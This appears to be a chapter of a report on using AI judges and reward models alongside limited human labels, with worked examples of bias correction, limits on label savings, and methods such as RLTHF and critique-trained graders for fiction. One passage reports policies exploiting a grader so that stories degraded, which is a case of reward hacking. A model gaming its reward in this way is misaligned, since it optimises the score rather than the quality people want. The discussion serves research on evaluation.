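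Writing the criteria for an AI judge takes little time but affects every label. Lambert's textbook reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. The prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence its verdict. Depth and detail tend to make an answer longer, so these instructions conflict. Whoever wrote them made a choice about taste, and the labels don't record that choice.

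The final human evaluation is the hardest part to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executive decisions, warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable.

In practice, when AI feedback replaces human labels, a model supplies the hundreds of thousands of scores that a training run needs, while people supply a few hundred or a few thousand judgements before and after the run. Liu and colleagues note that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. How much supervision is enough depends on how closely the model's judgements match people's.

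### Correcting a judge's average

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts, and a judge prefers the new model's answer in 62% of the pairs. People also compare 400 of these pairs, chosen at random. They prefer the new model in 54% of the 400, while the judge prefers it in 61% of the same pairs. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by about 7 points, which the developer can subtract:

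corrected win rate = AI average on all pairs + average of (human − AI) on the pairs people also judged

Here that gives 62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects for every bias the judge has on these texts, including unidentified ones, but only if the 400 pairs are a random sample. If people judged only the easiest pairs, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

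The correction has its own sampling error. If each verdict counts as 1 when the new model wins and 0 when it loses, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

(variance of the AI verdicts) / N + (variance of human − AI) / n

where N is the number of AI labels and n the number of human ones. With 10,000 AI labels the first part is tiny, so nearly all the error comes from the 400 human labels. The table assumes that the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

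| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 62% | 0.5 points |
| People alone, 400 pairs | 54% | 2.5 points |
| Simple correction | 55% | 2.5 points |
| Weighted correction | 54.5% | 2.2 points |

The judge's figure looks by far the most precise, but labelling more pairs would not remove its bias. The simple correction removes the bias but is no more precise than using the 400 human labels alone. With a less accurate judge, it would be less precise than those labels alone.

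The weighted version avoids this problem by relying on the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

human average + λ · (AI average on all pairs − AI average on the shared pairs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. In this example, the error is smallest when λ is about 0.49, so the estimate is 54% + 0.49 × 1 point, or about 54.5%. With the 10,000 AI labels added, the 400 human labels are as informative as about 520 human labels alone.

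*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. If the judge picks the new model in 83% of the pairs where people prefer it and in 35% of the pairs where they don't, a true win rate of 56% would produce the 62% that the judge reported. The paper also allows for error rates that differ between kinds of output, which would matter if a judge were reliable on advice but poor on poems.

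### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can achieve. They proved that when verdicts are simply win or lose and people label a random sample, no unbiased method has a smaller error than the weighted correction. Even with unlimited AI labels, it multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

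1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If two models are evenly matched and both the judge and the people choose each of them half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The formula then gives these limits for 400 human labels:

| Agreement with people | Correlation | Most that 400 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 417 |
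| 73% | 0.46 | 507 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 784 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2,105 |

Most judges tested on WritingPreferenceBench agreed with its annotators on about 60% of pairs or fewer, and a judge with that rate of agreement saves almost no human labelling. A judge that agrees 73% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with Reddit votes, would save about a fifth of the human labels. Both tests left out close pairs, so agreement would probably be lower in an ordinary comparison of two models.

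The paper's main theorem concerns new models that may be better than their judge. It assumes that the judge's verdicts match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The squared correlation then cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. If a model answers 90% of exam questions correctly and a judge marks 88% of its answers correctly, 400 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as at most 800 human labels alone, however many answers the judge marks.

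This assumption suits exams better than comparisons between stories. A model's "success rate" in a comparison is its win rate, and a judge's agreement rate of 75% is well above a win rate of 54%. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the correlation formula does and gives a limit of about 1.3.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on real data. In MT-Bench, experts had compared the answers of six chat models. Using GPT-4 as a judge would have less than doubled the value of the experts' labels for each model. On a multiple-choice test, the labels' value more than doubled only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

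Larger savings are possible when judging a task is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the most it can multiply the value of human labels by rises from two to four. However, the agreement rates above give little evidence that judging a story is easier than writing one for language models, as it often is for people. A specialised evaluator can also save labels, but the best reward models that Fein and colleagues trained, with 78% agreement, would multiply the value of human labels by only about 1.5.

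A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people prefer the new model in 90% of pairs, a judge that ignores the texts and picks the new model at random 90% of the time will agree with them on 82% of pairs. It has no overall bias, but its verdicts contain no information about which pairs the new model lost. A developer therefore needs to measure the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's on the actual texts. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* addresses how many human annotations this check requires and which texts people should annotate.

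### Correcting the labels used in training

The same idea can correct a training run. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights. The developer can compute it from many AI labels, then add a correction from the pairs that have both kinds of label: the gradient from the human labels minus the gradient from the AI labels. This removes the judge's bias on average, but the few human labels make the correction noisy.

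Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in return for less noise. Their method applies only a fraction a of the correction. With abundant AI labels, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the judge's bias in the gradient, n is the number of human-labelled pairs in the batch, and S is the noise per human-labelled pair that the AI labels can't remove. When B² equals S/n, the method applies half the correction. With four times as many human labels, it would apply 80%. If the judge has almost no bias, a is close to 0 and training relies on the AI labels.

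Frankel and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier correction methods for reward models, DPO and GRPO when human labels were scarce. None of these experiments shows how well the method works on fiction. Their largest DPO run used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, so the "human" labels there probably came from a model as well. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many AI ones, and its method outperforms simply mixing the two.

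### Sending doubtful pairs to people

These corrections use a random sample of pairs. For training data, a developer can instead ask people about the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
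3. They reverse the labels with which it disagrees most strongly, and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs, repeated several times for emphasis, and on the pairs that GPT-4o most likely got right. Then they repeat the process.

On dialogue, accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from GPT-4o's 75% to 90%, with people labelling 6% as many pairs as full human labelling would need. On summaries, it rose from 79% to 88% with 7% as many. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs barely helped. Running the loop without human labels left accuracy at about 75%, so the gain came from the human judgements.

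The researchers then used the improved labels to train policies with DPO. In comparisons judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the resulting dialogue policy beat the starting model 58% of the time, compared with 49% for a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels and 56% for one trained entirely on human labels.

The accuracy figures are surprisingly high, given that human raters in Lee and colleagues' summary data agreed only 73–77% of the time. The reference labels here were probably more consistent than individual raters' labels, which would make errors easier to find. In fiction, readers will also disagree about many of the doubtful pairs, and one reader's judgement of such a pair may be a poor guide to anyone else's.

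A judge's systematic biases are also hard to find this way. A reward model that has learned a judge's preference for longer stories assigns high confidence to the wrong labels, so those pairs never look doubtful. RLTHF checks fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those with high confidence, but a larger random sample would give better protection.

### Expert edits as preference labels

A professional's time is expensive, so it helps to get more from each judgement than a choice between two texts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that trained writers improved, making about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph yields a pair in which the edited version counts as better, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

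An edited pair is unusually informative because the two texts share their content and differ only where the writer saw a problem. The writer also never has to choose between two bad paragraphs. When the researchers added the edits back to a draft one at a time, the median score from their reward model rose by about 0.2 with each edit, even though the model had trained only on drafts with all the edits or none.

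They trained the reward model on 1,000 of the paragraphs and tested it on five sets of comparisons. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred text.

| Comparisons | Labels from | Trained on edits | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against machine writing | Experts | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
| Long texts, human and machine | Experts | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| Paragraphs from the editing dataset | Experts | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
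| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers from LM Arena | The public | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% |

The model trained on edits averages 74%, but the human-against-machine comparisons inflate that figure. A commercial detector of AI-written text, which doesn't judge quality, scored 100% on them. Without that set, the model's average falls to 68%, which is still good for so few examples and far better than GPT-4o's 49% on the remaining four sets.

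Nine professional writers then checked whether the scores were useful. For each of 100 machine-written drafts, another model produced 20 edited versions and the reward model chose the best. Three writers ranked that version, the original draft and a random edit. The chosen version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points.

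The check cost about $3,000, at $100 for every ten rankings. It tested the reward model as a way to choose among edits. Nobody has shown that the model's scores would remain reliable if a policy were trained against them.

### A reward from human ratings of advice

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) also used human ratings to train policies that advise writers. It trained three small reward models on people's ratings of 1,920 pieces of machine-written advice. One scored whether the advice addressed the story's biggest problem, another whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. The policies were then trained with GRPO on about 900 stories from each of three collections, without any examples of ideal advice.

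Five people with writing or editing experience each rated 600 pieces of advice from 1 to 5. The average rating for overall constructiveness rose from 3.55 for the starting model, Gemma 2 9B, to 3.69 after training on all three rewards. A version trained only on whether the advice would improve the story averaged 4.01, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.19. A developer with a small budget for labels may therefore gain more by asking people one well-chosen question than by asking several.

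The small reward models also predicted the five raters' scores slightly better than a panel of much larger prompted models did (correlations of 0.43 and 0.38, respectively). Both correlations are modest, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

### Written criticism from an expert

An expert can also explain a judgement in writing. Ye and Benton trained a policy on a small grader's scores and periodically updated the grader with expert critiques of the policy's latest stories. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert, so the experiment tests how efficiently a grader can learn from critiques rather than how well it can learn human taste.

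Training directly on the expert's marks took roughly 150,000 marked stories. The updated graders achieved much of the same gain with far fewer:

| How the grader learned | Expert samples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written from critiques | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smallest budget | About 7,500 | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, largest budget | About 50,000 | 100% |

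A grader trained on as many marks as the largest run, but without the written critiques, was much easier to exploit, and the stories began to get worse within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Training on critiques alone would suit human editors, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to give it a mark out of 100.

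The result also held for a different task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Fine-tuning on critiques achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert samples.

Even a reduced number of samples can be a lot of work for one person. An editor who spent 15 minutes on each 1,000-word story would need about 1,900 hours to critique 7,500 of them, roughly a year of full-time work. Ye and Benton tried to reduce the number of samples needed by choosing stories on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random. Their result may differ from RLTHF's because they only put a handful of critiques in the grader's prompt, rather than relabelling thousands of pairs.

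### Whose taste the labels represent

When a few hundred people's judgements guide a whole training run, it matters a great deal who those people are. Writers from leading US graduate writing programmes checked the edit-based reward model, which did no better than chance at predicting the public's choices in LM Arena. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the LM Arena labels are broader and noisier, but the public may also want different things from a text than trained writers do.

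Researchers can build their own ranking of quality into the labels without asking readers to rate the text. For a later version of their model, Chakrabarty and colleagues added paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they all scored 10, and paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines, which they all scored 7.5. The new model rated award-winning authors well above language models, partly because of the scores the researchers had assigned.

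Annotators' culture matters as well as their expertise. Stahl and colleagues warn that their policy follows its annotators' consensus, and so may discourage dialects, unusual styles and other cultures' storytelling. Liu and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset of how 1,500 people in 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models, with details about each person. Developers can use these records to check whether an average preference hides a division between groups.

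The corrected win rate of 55% could average over a disagreement between groups of labellers. Suppose 200 of the 400 human labels came from literary editors, who preferred the new model in 48% of pairs, and 200 from general readers, who preferred it in 60%. If the judge chose the new model in 61% of both sets, the corrected figure is 49% for editors and 61% for general readers. The overall 55% describes neither group, and it would have been lower if the developer had recruited more editors.

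Reporting the groups separately solves this but needs more human labels. Each figure now uses only 200 human judgements, which raises the standard error from 2.5 points to about 3.5. To restore the original precision, the developer would need 400 human labels from each group, and more AI labels could not replace them.
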